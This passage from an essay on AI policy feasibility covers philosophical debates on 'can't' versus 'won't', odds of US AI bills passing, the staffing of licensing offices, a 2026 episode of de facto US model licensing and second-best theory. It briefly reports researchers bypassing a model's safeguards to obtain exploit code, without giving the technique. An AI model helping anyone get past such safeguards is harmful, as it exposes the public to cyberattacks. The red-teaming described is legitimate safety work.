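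For an outcome to be feasible, people must also be able to meet all its requirements together. Suppose a legislature has ten weeks of debating time left, and a bill on testing AI models needs six while a bill on children's chatbots needs seven. The legislature could pass either bill but not both. A coalition that defends its five demands one at a time can easily overlook such conflicts.

Wiens doubts that anyone can estimate the frontier with confidence, especially beyond the medium term, which seriously limits an account meant to give a flat yes or no. It probably works better as a list of questions about what the proposal would use up, which of those things are missing, whether anyone could obtain them, and what would go short as a result. Anyone who wants to know the odds still has to estimate them, and the estimate depends heavily on whose willingness they assume.

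### What people can't do and what they won't

The philosopher David Estlund thinks that critics of demanding political theories often confuse being unable to do something with being unwilling to do it. In *Precis of Utopophobia*, Estlund (2020) points out that he will never dance like a chicken during a lecture, although he could easily do it. On his account, a person can do something if she would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. So even if people have no duty to do what they can't do, they may still have a duty to do what they are unwilling to do.

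Some people seem unable even to want to comply. Estlund imagines Messy Bill, who dumps his rubbish because he is too selfish to bring himself to do otherwise. Nobody would accept that as an excuse. Estlund then supposes that Nina has the same excuse, then Kim, and eventually the whole human race, and he sees no point at which it becomes a good one. So even if selfishness is part of human nature, that doesn't refute a theory of justice that asks people to be less selfish.

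Wiens disputed this in *Motivational limitations on the demands of justice*, arguing that a lack of motivation can limit what justice demands of someone who has made an honest effort to overcome it. Estlund defended his position in *Reply to Wiens* (2015). The disagreement has limited bearing on bills and treaties because Estlund never meant his argument to protect them. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), he had already called any institutional proposal that ignores how people will actually behave "worthless".

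In *Against Utopianism*, Enoch (2018) explains how both of Estlund's claims can be true. Politics always involves several agents. My refusal to do something doesn't refute the claim that I ought to do it, but it can change what you ought to do. For example, Professor Procrastinate, a character in the philosophical literature, accepts requests to review papers and then doesn't write the reviews. He ought to accept and write the review on time. But if his assistant answers his letters, she ought to decline, because she knows he won't write it.

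Suppose a child is drowning and the lifeguard on duty won't jump in. A bystander who can swim then has to do it. Enoch thinks the bystander should treat the lifeguard's inaction as a fact about the situation, like the depth of the water. Whether the lifeguard is also doing wrong makes no difference to what the bystander owes the child. Enoch adds a qualification that is important in politics. Treating someone's bad behaviour as settled may encourage more of it, and that effect is also a fact to consider.

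Enoch and Lawford-Smith agree that when people ask what is feasible for them, they should set aside their own reluctance but take everyone else's into account.

### Four speakers, one sentence

Take the sentence "A pause is infeasible", where a pause means that developers stop training more capable models for a year.

A lab chief who says his own company can't pause AI development is wrong, since he can cancel a training run. He may fear that rivals would overtake him, which is a reason not to pause alone, but he could still do it. If he means that the whole industry won't pause, he is predicting what other people will do, and he may be right.

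*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sorts his proposals for slowing AI development by who would have to act. Anthropic can let outside evaluators work inside the company, and has committed to doing so whatever its rivals do. Limits agreed among labs in democratic countries would need government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Worldwide limits would need the cooperation of authoritarian governments. Amodei also writes that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. That is an objection to the value of a pause rather than its feasibility, though people often call a proposal infeasible when they mean it isn't worth doing.

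In December 2026 Amodei said he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, as Betz reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026). According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he put the chances of China joining at "very low" and added, "but we should try". The two remarks are consistent, because a small chance of a large benefit can justify an attempt. But the odds don't depend only on China, because lab chiefs have some influence over whether the American government makes a serious offer.

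Whether a senator is right to call a pause on advanced AI infeasible depends on how many of her colleagues support it. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. If 59 other senators support a pause, her vote would be enough to pass it, so calling it infeasible only means she won't vote for it. If 30 do, she is probably right that it wouldn't pass, but she can still introduce a bill or press her party's leaders. Bernie Sanders, for example, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI.

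Legal obstacles also depend on who is making the proposal. In Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), Nuala O'Connor, an expert on technology governance, says it is uncertain whether any legal mechanism exists for a federally mandated pause. An official who has to work within existing law may be unable to order one, but Congress could try to create the mechanism.

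A campaigner can't cancel a training run or vote on a pause herself, so when she calls a pause infeasible, she is predicting what others will do. She can reasonably take their reluctance into account. But her job is to change what they will do, so she also has to estimate how much her campaign could influence them. If she leaves that out, she assumes her own work has no effect.

The sentence means something different again when a foreign government uses it. A country with no frontier lab can't pause anything, though it could host talks or offer inspectors. China has such labs, so its participation depends largely on what its leaders want. An American may reasonably say that China is unlikely to join, but Beijing would be making Messy Bill's excuse if it gave the same reason for staying out. The public signs are not encouraging. When several American lab chiefs called for a slowdown in September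 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fear-mongering" and called for open and inclusive development, as the state news agency Xinhua reported in *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). In the remarks Xinhua carried, he neither accepted nor rejected a joint pause.

Each government can also cite the other's inaction as a reason not to act. Estlund describes a patient who will die unless one doctor, Slice, operates and another, Patch, stitches the wound. Surgery without stitches would only make the death agonising. Both doctors go golfing, and each would have gone whatever the other did. Slice shouldn't cut if nobody will stitch, and Patch has nothing to stitch, so neither seems to have broken a duty, yet the patient seems to have been wronged. Estlund concludes that some moral requirements apply to a combination of people without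 applying to any one of them. Washington and Beijing could be in this position over a pause, each correctly predicting that the other won't stop. But governments can talk to each other, and one that relies on this prediction without ever asking the other to stop might have changed the other's decision by asking.

### Four in ten or one in twenty-five

Suppose congressional leaders would have a 0.4 chance of passing a bill on AI testing if they tried. There is a 0.1 chance that they will try, and if they don't, the bill has no chance. All these numbers are invented for illustration. The probability that the bill passes is

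0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.04.

Both 0.4 and 0.04 are correct, but 0.4 is the chance of success if the leaders try, while 0.04 takes into account that they may not try. The leaders must use 0.4 because they decide whether to try. A leader who refuses to bring the bill forward because it has only a 4 per cent chance is reasoning in a circle, since the figure is that low mainly because she probably won't bring it forward. Voters who judge her afterwards should also use 0.4, because that was the chance she gave up.

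An outsider who can't affect the leaders may use 0.04. A foundation choosing between this bill and a state bill with a 0.15 chance of passing would waste money if it pretended that the congressional leaders were eager. *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* (Carey, 2025) argues that people judge feasibility for several purposes, which require different probabilities. We allocate blame by asking what would have happened if someone had tried, but to plan a strategy we need to know what people will actually do. Carey imagines activists who want to abolish capital punishment and know that voters care more about its cost than about human dignity. Planning as if the voters cared about dignity would be irresponsible, even though they could care about it and perhaps deserve blame for not doing so.

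Most campaigners fall between the leaders and the powerless outsider, because they can slightly change a bill's chance of passing. If t is the chance that the leaders try and s is the chance of success if they do, the bill passes with probability t × s. When t is 0.1 and s is 0.4, that probability is 0.04. Raising t to 0.3 increases it to 0.12, while raising s by the same amount, to 0.6, increases it only to 0.06. When leaders are unlikely to try, improving the text of a bill or winning over one more backbencher achieves little unless it also makes the leaders more willing. Raising s would matter more if t were already 0.9.

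Carey allows one exception to the rule that people should ignore their own reluctance. They may need to predict their own motives when these are likely to change. A leader who has dropped three difficult bills halfway through might reasonably doubt that she will finish a fourth. She could announce a date for the vote, which would make it embarrassing to give up. If she knows that even this won't stop her from giving up, and a failed attempt would discredit the idea for years, she may do better to leave the bill to someone else, as Professor Procrastinate should with the review.

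### How fast the odds moved in the United States

In September 2024 the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans, undergo audits and be able to shut their models down. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how they were used. The veto was poor evidence that California would not regulate frontier AI, because in September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not require audits or a shutdown mechanism, and these milder terms are part of the reason Newsom signed it.

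The change came later and faster in Washington. In June 2026 Amodei said that an executive order by President Trump should go further and that the government should require tests of advanced models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that the companies' products might threaten human existence. Within a week, members of both parties were promoting AI bills together, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme for evaluating AI systems. Other pairs were promoting a compulsory "kill switch" and a broader law on frontier models.

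The leaders weren't willing. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a recess lasting until after the November elections, and Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. In the example's terms, sponsors were working on s while the people who controlled t refused to act.

The midterms changed who those people would be. Democrats won both houses and take control in January 2027. O'Connor told Newsweek that she expected a lot of activity in Congress and that AI companies should prepare for some action on safety. Sanders said that AI had become a major campaign issue across the country, though he wants a pause and so has a reason to see the results that way. Any bill would still need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

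If the chance that leaders would try rose from 0.1 to 0.6 while s stayed at 0.4, the bill's chance of passing would rise from 0.04 to 0.24 (again, invented figures). A change of leaders that had little to do with AI could thus make the bill six times as likely to pass. Public opinion may have mattered less than it appears. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, but that support doesn't show which guardrails people would accept, and it doesn't make a Speaker schedule a vote.

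The shift may not last or produce a law. In early December the bills were still pending. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, said that Congress would never "bite the hand that feeds it", meaning the technology companies that pay for campaigns. Solender notes that the parties now cooperate mostly in crises, and points to the laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns that passed after the pandemic and the January 6 attack on the Capitol. If fear of AI fades, the bills might lose votes.

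### Before writing "politically impossible"

These two years are a short record from one country, but they show how easily a true statement about a bill can become a false one about a policy. "This governor will not sign SB 1047" was correct, but "California will not regulate frontier AI" was false, even though it sounded like a summary of the same event. Similarly, "The House will not vote on AI before the election" was a sound forecast for a limited period. Shortening it to "Federal AI law is politically impossible" would have removed the date, the bill and the name of the person blocking it, which readers needed in order to know when to check again.

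The forecast should also cover the period in which the proposal will come up. A congressional aide deciding what to attach to a spending bill needs this month's odds. Someone starting a ten-year programme to develop treaty inspections needs the odds for the mid-2030s, and the present Speaker's opinions are a poor guide to those. An honest analyst forecasting that far ahead may have to give a range as wide as 5 to 50 per cent and admit that it is mostly guesswork.

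Low odds today are also a poor reason to stop preparing. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their bill a year before the September alarm, so they had a text ready when other members began looking for one. If everyone had treated the earlier odds as permanent, Congress would have had fewer bills to choose from when they changed. Drafting a bill takes few resources compared with campaigning for it, so it can make sense to draft one that has a 4 per cent chance and campaign for something else.

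## Measuring what governments can carry out

Even a bill that is very likely to pass may assign work to an office that can't do it. Legislators often find this out late, because they can read a statute before they vote but can't yet meet the people who will carry it out. They can easily make the mistake of assuming that the office will work roughly as the statute describes.

The best-known name for this kind of mistake comes from the economist Harold Demsetz. In *Information and Efficiency*, Demsetz (1969) criticised what he called the nirvana approach, in which an analyst compares an existing arrangement with an ideal and treats any gap as proof of failure. He wanted economists to compare real arrangements with one another instead. According to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, his target was the economist Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that free markets invest too little in invention. Demsetz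 argued that this shortfall didn't show that a government would do better, because governments have shortfalls too.

The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) quotes a passage in which Harold Demsetz names three fallacies encouraged by comparing real institutions with an ideal. All three turn up in arguments about AI. The first is that the grass is always greener. Some people argue that the state should test AI models because labs test their own models badly, but this follows only if the state would do it better. The second is the free lunch, which means faulting an arrangement for a drawback that every arrangement has. An example is the demand that a lab release only models that no user can trick into misbehaving, which nobody knows how to build. The third is that people could be different, as when a plan relies on examiners who never want a better-paid job at a lab.

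Demsetz's rule is hard to follow. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, points out that Demsetz had broken it two years earlier, in an essay on property rights that was meant to compare institutions but analysed only one. Both sides of the debate over AI licensing break it too. Supporters may compare the labs' actual record with an imagined licensing office, while opponents may compare an actual bureaucracy with an imagined lab that always follows its own safety policy.

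The fair comparison for an imperfect regulator is imperfect voluntary practice. Suppose, for illustration, that ten dangerous models would come up for release over a decade, that the labs' own tests would stop five, and that a licensing office would stop two more. The office would fall short of the ideal because three dangerous models would still get out, but it would prevent two releases that voluntary practice would have allowed. That gain has to be weighed against the office's budget and the delays to harmless models. It also depends on the labs testing as carefully as they did before the office existed.

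### The jobs a licence creates

A government can be good at one part of a task and bad at another, so it isn't very useful to call it capable or incapable as a whole. Licensing frontier models has at least six parts. Officials have to find the developers, which requires a definition of who counts and a way to spot labs that don't come forward. They need access to the models, through a legal power or the labs' consent. They have to test the models, which takes skilled staff, computing power and secure rooms. Someone independent enough to refuse a licence has to make the decision, using a standard written in advance. Someone has to enforce refusals. Labs also need a way to appeal to people who can see the evidence, even if it is secret.

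The first five jobs work like links in a chain. Suppose the office learns of 90 per cent of dangerous models, gets proper access to 80 per cent of those, and detects the danger in half of the ones it tests. It then refuses a licence in 80 per cent of the cases where it has found a danger, and 90 per cent of its refusals hold. With these invented figures, the share of dangerous models it stops is

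0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.26.

About three quarters of the dangerous models get through, even though no single figure is below a half. Finding every developer would raise the share the office stops to only 0.29, while raising the detection rate from 0.5 to 0.75 would raise it to 0.39. A campaigner who can make only one request of the finance ministry should therefore find out which job is weakest. The calculation leaves out appeals because they correct the opposite error, in which the office blocks a harmless model.

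### Four kinds of regulation

Different rules take different work to carry out. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) assessed disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as ways for the United States to regulate AI. They asked whether the technology needed to comply exists and whether the government has the institutions to supervise compliance. They largely set aside whether Congress would pass any of these measures.

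Disclosure rules oblige companies to reveal facts about their systems. Companies do the writing, but officials need enough expertise to know what to ask for and to check the answers, and a rule may require information that nobody can collect. Registration depends more on finding developers. The criteria for who must register may not match how dangerous a system is, and the agency must handle the volume of entries, companies that evade the rule, and other agencies that claim authority over the same subject. A register would narrow the gap between what companies and officials know, though the article warns that it could also undermine independent evaluation.

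Licensing requires all six jobs, plus a standard that makes sense whatever people use the model for. Such a standard is difficult to set for a general-purpose model, which may draft a wedding speech for one customer and computer code for the next. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford HAI policy brief on the same research, says a licensing regime would need a dedicated agency, clear eligibility criteria and standards for testing before release. Setting these up would take months, if not years. The brief also warns that licensing could burden developers with few resources the most and leave the market to a handful of rich companies.

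Auditing moves the testing to outside firms, so the state needs fewer testers of its own. But the state must make sure that auditors use the same criteria and stay independent of the companies they examine. Guha and colleagues sum up auditing as effective but expensive.

An office could do all its jobs well and still achieve little if the rule is aimed at the wrong thing. Guha and colleagues use biological weapons as their example. In 2023 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that, within an hour, chatbots had helped students without scientific training identify pathogens that could cause a pandemic and learn how to obtain them. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. They argued that if the information was already public, controls on laboratories or suppliers of raw materials might do more good than controls on language models. Models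 have become far more capable since then, so the comparison with Wikipedia is out of date, but an assessor still has to ask how much harm a rule would prevent if everybody obeyed it.

### A drug regulator for AI

People who propose licensing AI often have the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in mind, because it must approve a new drug before any company can sell it in America. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which the developer must run certain experiments and the government grants or refuses a licence based at least partly on the results.

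They concluded that simply copying drug regulation would work badly for frontier AI. One problem is defining the product. A pill has a fixed recipe, but a lab may update a model every few weeks, and other companies build their own products on it. Another is estimating the harm. A drug trial can estimate how many patients will suffer a side effect, but nobody has a comparable way to estimate the chance that a model will help start a war. Harm from a model can also spread to people who never used it, and several firms may be responsible, for instance the one that trained the model, the one that adapted it and the one that sold it to the public.

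Carpenter and Ezell didn't reject the idea permanently. They thought regulators could learn from lighter forms of AI regulation and from better test methods, which might overcome some of the difficulties. Their conclusion matters for staffing as well as law, because regulators who don't yet know which experiments to require can't know whom to hire.

### Three existing offices

Some governments already have bodies that test frontier models or supervise their developers. In the United States, this body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, for which Congress set aside up to $10 million in its 2024 budget. CAISI depends on agreements with companies, which don't let it refuse a release. After alarm in spring 2026 about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to give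 CAISI early access to their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Will Test Frontier AI Before Release as Security Reviews Expand*. CAISI planned to test versions without their safeguards, which can reveal abilities that the public version hides.

Britain's AI Security Institute started with far more money. The government gave its forerunner, a taskforce set up in 2023, an initial £100 million. The institute also relies on the labs' consent, because no British statute requires developers to submit models. It has still obtained access that many regulators would like to have, and it was among the bodies that tested the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before the model's release in June 2026.

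The European Union did the opposite and wrote the legal powers first. When the European Commission announced its AI Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including lawyers, policy officials and technical specialists. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

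The funding and headcounts here are the ones the offices started with, so anyone judging a bill today needs this year's figures. How the offices compare matters more than the totals. Brussels has legal powers that neither London's institute nor CAISI has, while London showed that money and technical credibility can win access without a statute. All of them compete for staff with companies that can expand specialist teams faster than most government offices can. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch by transferring people from other teams.

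### How America got a licence without a law

In 2026 the American government began deciding when some frontier models could be released, although Congress had passed no licensing law and the president had said he did not intend to require licences. This is the best available evidence of what a powerful state can and can't do at short notice.

On 2 June, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, with a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would designate a model as a "covered frontier model". In the same period, they had to set up a voluntary framework through which developers could give the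 government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order expressly barred reading this part of it as authorising a mandatory licence.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. On Friday 12 June, an order under export-control law barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

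Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the government's concern. The company later learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. Most of these details come from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in making the finding look minor. But it named the other models, so outsiders who have the Amazon report can check the claim.

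Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with officials on a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of attempts but also blocked more harmless requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, judged both extraordinarily strong. The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

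Before Anthropic's case had ended, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and gave the government the partners' names, but said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch.

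The framework was ready by the August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but the administration then decided not to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models, whose developers don't release the underlying files, and it doesn't clearly define the "state-of-the-art" capabilities that bring a model within its scope. Semafor reported industry concern that firms outside the briefings might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. Officials had also told CAISI to pause its public reports on the models it reviewed while the order took effect, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Gizmodo.

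The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Later that month, the two sides agreed to narrow the request to the text of the framework, the identity of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the scheme. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). It withheld the seven-page framework under exemptions for classified material, information protected by other statutes, and internal or privileged communications.

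Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare in October, called the result a de facto licensing system. He listed unanswered questions about which models it covers, who has seen the framework and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In an earlier article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he had argued that the steps together created a licence, though no single one did. He wrote that OpenAI's consent was voluntary "in name only" because it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

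The center is a progressive think tank critical of the administration. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a group with quite different politics, had reached much the same conclusion in June, and an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that a "de facto licensing regime" was coming. The label seems fair for the summer's events. Any company that wanted to release a top model had to consider that the government had just shut one down, and two companies waited for permission. It is harder to say how the framework has worked since, because the government keeps its text secret.

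### Strong arms and weak eyes

The American system performs very unevenly across the six jobs. Officials had little trouble finding developers, since there were only a few at the frontier and they announced their models. But the framework leaves out open models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. Officials gained access quickly through voluntary agreements, though these look less voluntary after June.

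The testing depended heavily on the company being tested. Amazon's researchers found the weakness, and Anthropic built the fix. Anthropic then promised to have technical staff work alongside government evaluators and to provide computing power for government tests. Such help may be the fastest way for an office to learn, but it leaves the office in a weak position to disagree with the company providing it.

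Under the order, the NSA director sets the threshold and determines which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outside expert to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, while the agencies make the final decisions. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI labs for funding.

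Enforcement was by far the strongest part. The government took a model away from hundreds of millions of people in one evening. But it used a law about foreigners' access to American technology, so it could not target the suspected flaw, and Americans lost the model too. There was also no clear route of appeal. The order creates no right that companies could enforce in court, and Anthropic got its models back by negotiating. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes this as the administration's usual way of governing, through broad executive discretion that bypasses ordinary rules.

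A capable state will not necessarily be careful. The government acted within a few hours, then took 18 days to settle whether it should have. Conner worries about worse uses of the same power, such as approving a model from a company in which the president's family has invested while blocking its rival. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders who can't see the rules would find it hard to tell if it did.

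### How many testers a licence needs

A bill's sponsors can estimate staffing before they vote, with figures rough enough to fit on a postcard. Suppose developers release 12 frontier models a year, that testing one takes 180 staff-days, and that a tester works 200 days a year. All three inputs are invented for illustration. The office needs

12 × 180 ÷ 200 = 10.8,

or about 11 full-time testers.

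That is an average, and releases don't arrive evenly. If one company releases four models in seven weeks, and each takes 180 staff-days to test, the office has 720 staff-days of work to do in 35 working days. It then needs about 21 testers at once, even if no other company releases anything. Eleven testers would take about 13 weeks, so the office must either keep the last model waiting for about six weeks or cut its tests roughly in half.

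The American time limit is also tight. Thirty days contain about 21 working days, so 180 person-days of testing on a single model would occupy between 8 and 9 people in an 11-person office for the whole period. Testers also aren't interchangeable. A hacking specialist can't fill in for a biologist, so an office with three biologists may run short of biologists while its other staff have time to spare.

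The most doubtful input is the 180 staff-days. Anthropic says that government bodies, outside organisations and its own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. At eight hours a day, 180 staff-days is 1,440 hours, and a serious examination would cover much more than safeguards, so the figure may well be too low. At 360 staff-days, the office would need about 22 testers on average and 41 in the busy period. AI agents can now do a good deal of testing, which could reduce the staff needed, but the office would then have to buy more computing power and employ people who can tell when the agents have missed something.

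An office that needs 21 testers at its busiest could employ 11 all year and borrow the other 10 from the research centres, provided that contracts and security clearances are in place before the busy period starts. A legislator reading a licensing bill can check whether it includes such an arrangement and what happens if the office runs out of time.

### Does capacity only grow when someone demands it?

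A serious objection to measuring what governments can carry out is that legislatures don't pay for inspectors to enforce a law that doesn't exist. If they also refuse to pass the law because there are no inspectors, they will have neither. That reasoning is circular, like that of a congressional leader who won't bring forward a bill because it is unlikely to pass. On this view, advocates should demand the licensing law first and let the staff follow.

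In drug regulation, government capacity did catch up with demand, but it took about thirty years. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove to the FDA that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The agency struggled with the work, and for years critics complained that Europeans were getting useful medicines earlier than Americans. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. The agency hired hundreds of them, and decisions became much faster.

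Events in 2026 moved faster, with more mixed results. Within weeks of the Mythos alarm, CAISI had agreements with more companies, and the framework was complete two months after the June order. But the order provided no new money, so its instructions depended on funds Congress had already made available, and its main staffing provision widened an existing route for hiring cybersecurity specialists. Demand also reduced one kind of capacity, since CAISI had to stop telling the public what it found. Germany may be a better example, as it is building a new AI institute around staff from two existing agencies. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that a junior minister has indicated that the new institute will grow in scope and capacity, though so far that is only an intention.

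A legal requirement isn't the only thing that leads governments to build testing capacity. Britain's government funded a body to test frontier models before any statute required one. Political leaders can demand this capacity directly, and legislators who don't yet want licensing might still vote to fund testers.

The objection is therefore right that low capacity today is a weak reason to reject a law for good, but it doesn't address the years before capacity is sufficient. If an office starts with 5 testers and gains 4 a year (again, invented figures), after a year and a half it will have the 11 it needs on average, and after four years it will have the 21 it needs in a busy period. Sponsors can estimate these dates and set the start of each legal duty accordingly.

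It also matters who suffers when an office that tests AI models falls behind. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until the FDA decides, so slow reviews cost it money, and the industry eventually accepted fees to speed them up. If a law let an AI lab release its model whenever the office missed a deadline, the lab would lose nothing from a shortage of testers. The public would bear the risk, mostly without knowing it, and the office would have few allies when it asked for more staff.

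## Checking whether part of the ideal is worse than none of it

A government that can't afford a fully staffed licensing office can still open a smaller one, which is often better than having none. But the parts of an arrangement can depend on one another, and a part that works well inside the whole may do harm without the rest. Economists have studied this problem, known as the problem of the second best, since the 1950s.

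The political theorist Robert Goodin gave an everyday example, quoted in Wiens (2019), *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*. Your ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce, but the dealer has none and offers you a new silver Ford or a one-year-old black Mercedes. The Ford matches your ideal in two of three respects and the Mercedes in none, yet you may well prefer the Mercedes.

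Goodin conceded that this kind of trouble comes mainly from describing the options by surface features. Colour and model year are poor stand-ins for what a buyer wants from a car, and on comfort the Mercedes is probably nearer to the Rolls. The country that repealed its whistleblower law to look more like the ideal regime made a similar mistake. But two economists proved that getting as close to the ideal as possible isn't always safe, even for people who describe their options by what really matters.

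### Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem

In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that there is no general justification for advising governments to make as many markets competitive as they can when some markets will remain uncompetitive. The advice was appealing because economists had shown that an economy made up entirely of perfectly competitive markets is efficient, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. No real economy is like that. Lipsey and Lancaster took the name "second best" from James Meade, who had worked through particular cases.

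Their proof starts from a choice of quantities x₁ to xₙ, one for each good. A function F gives the total value of any combination, and the equation G = 0 describes which combinations the economy can produce. The task is to maximise F subject to G. Write Fᵢ for the value that a little more of good i would add, and Gᵢ for the productive capacity it would use up. At the best combination, every good i satisfies

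Fᵢ / Fₙ = Gᵢ / Gₙ,

where n is some good chosen as a yardstick. The left side is the amount of good n that people would willingly give up for a little more of good i. The right side is the amount they would have to give up. If the two differ, some swap would raise total value.

*Assessing Ideal Theories* (Wiens 2015) illustrates this with an economy of apples, bananas and coconuts. A pound of apples costs $3 to produce and sells for $3. A coconut costs $1.50 to produce, but a monopolist sells it for $3. Shoppers therefore treat a coconut and a pound of apples as equally valuable, although growers could produce two coconuts for the cost of one pound of apples. People would gain from having more coconuts and fewer apples, but the monopoly prevents this.

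Suppose nobody can remove the monopoly. The condition for coconuts (good 1) and apples (good n) then fails by some factor k, which is 2 in this case:

F₁ / Fₙ = k × G₁ / Gₙ.

Should the government still keep the banana market competitive? Lipsey and Lancaster added the failed condition to the problem as a further limit and solved it again. The conditions for the other goods become

Fᵢ / Fₙ = (Gᵢ / Gₙ) × C, with C = (1 + μHᵢ / βGᵢ) ÷ (1 + μHₙ / βGₙ).

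In the correction term C, β reflects how much value is lost to the limit on production, μ reflects how much is lost to the blocked condition, and Hᵢ measures how much a little more of good i would shift the blocked balance. Bananas matter to the coconut problem because people who eat more bananas may want fewer coconuts. Unless C equals 1, the rule that was right for bananas in the ideal economy is wrong in this one. Lipsey and Lancaster concluded that the remaining conditions, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable".

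The correction disappears if extra bananas and extra apples leave the balance between coconuts and apples unchanged, because both H terms are then zero and C is 1. Economists call this independence separability. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, agreed that parts of an economy that don't affect each other raise no second-best problem, but said he knew of few proven cases of separability, if any. Policies may be easier to separate than goods. A botched rule on children's chatbots probably doesn't change how strictly an office should test models for help with weapons, so a legislator can judge the two rules separately.

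The corrections can be large. In *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, Lipsey (2012) calculated them for an economy with three goods that cost the same and people like equally. One good is untaxed, and another carries a 10 per cent tax that nobody can remove. In the ideal economy the third good would be untaxed too, but here the best tax on it is 4.6 per cent. If the fixed tax is 100 per cent, the best tax on the third good is 26.1 per cent, and abolishing any existing tax on it of up to 61 per cent makes people worse off. The fixed tax leads people to buy too little of the good that carries it, and taxing the third good leads some of them to switch back.

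Rules for AI could interact in a similar way. Suppose a law can reach closed models but not open ones. Every extra burden on closed models then gives developers a reason to release open models instead. The best rules for closed models might therefore be somewhat laxer than if the law covered both. How much laxer would depend on how many developers would switch, and a lab that makes its money by selling access has strong reasons not to.

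### Which obstacles upset the rest

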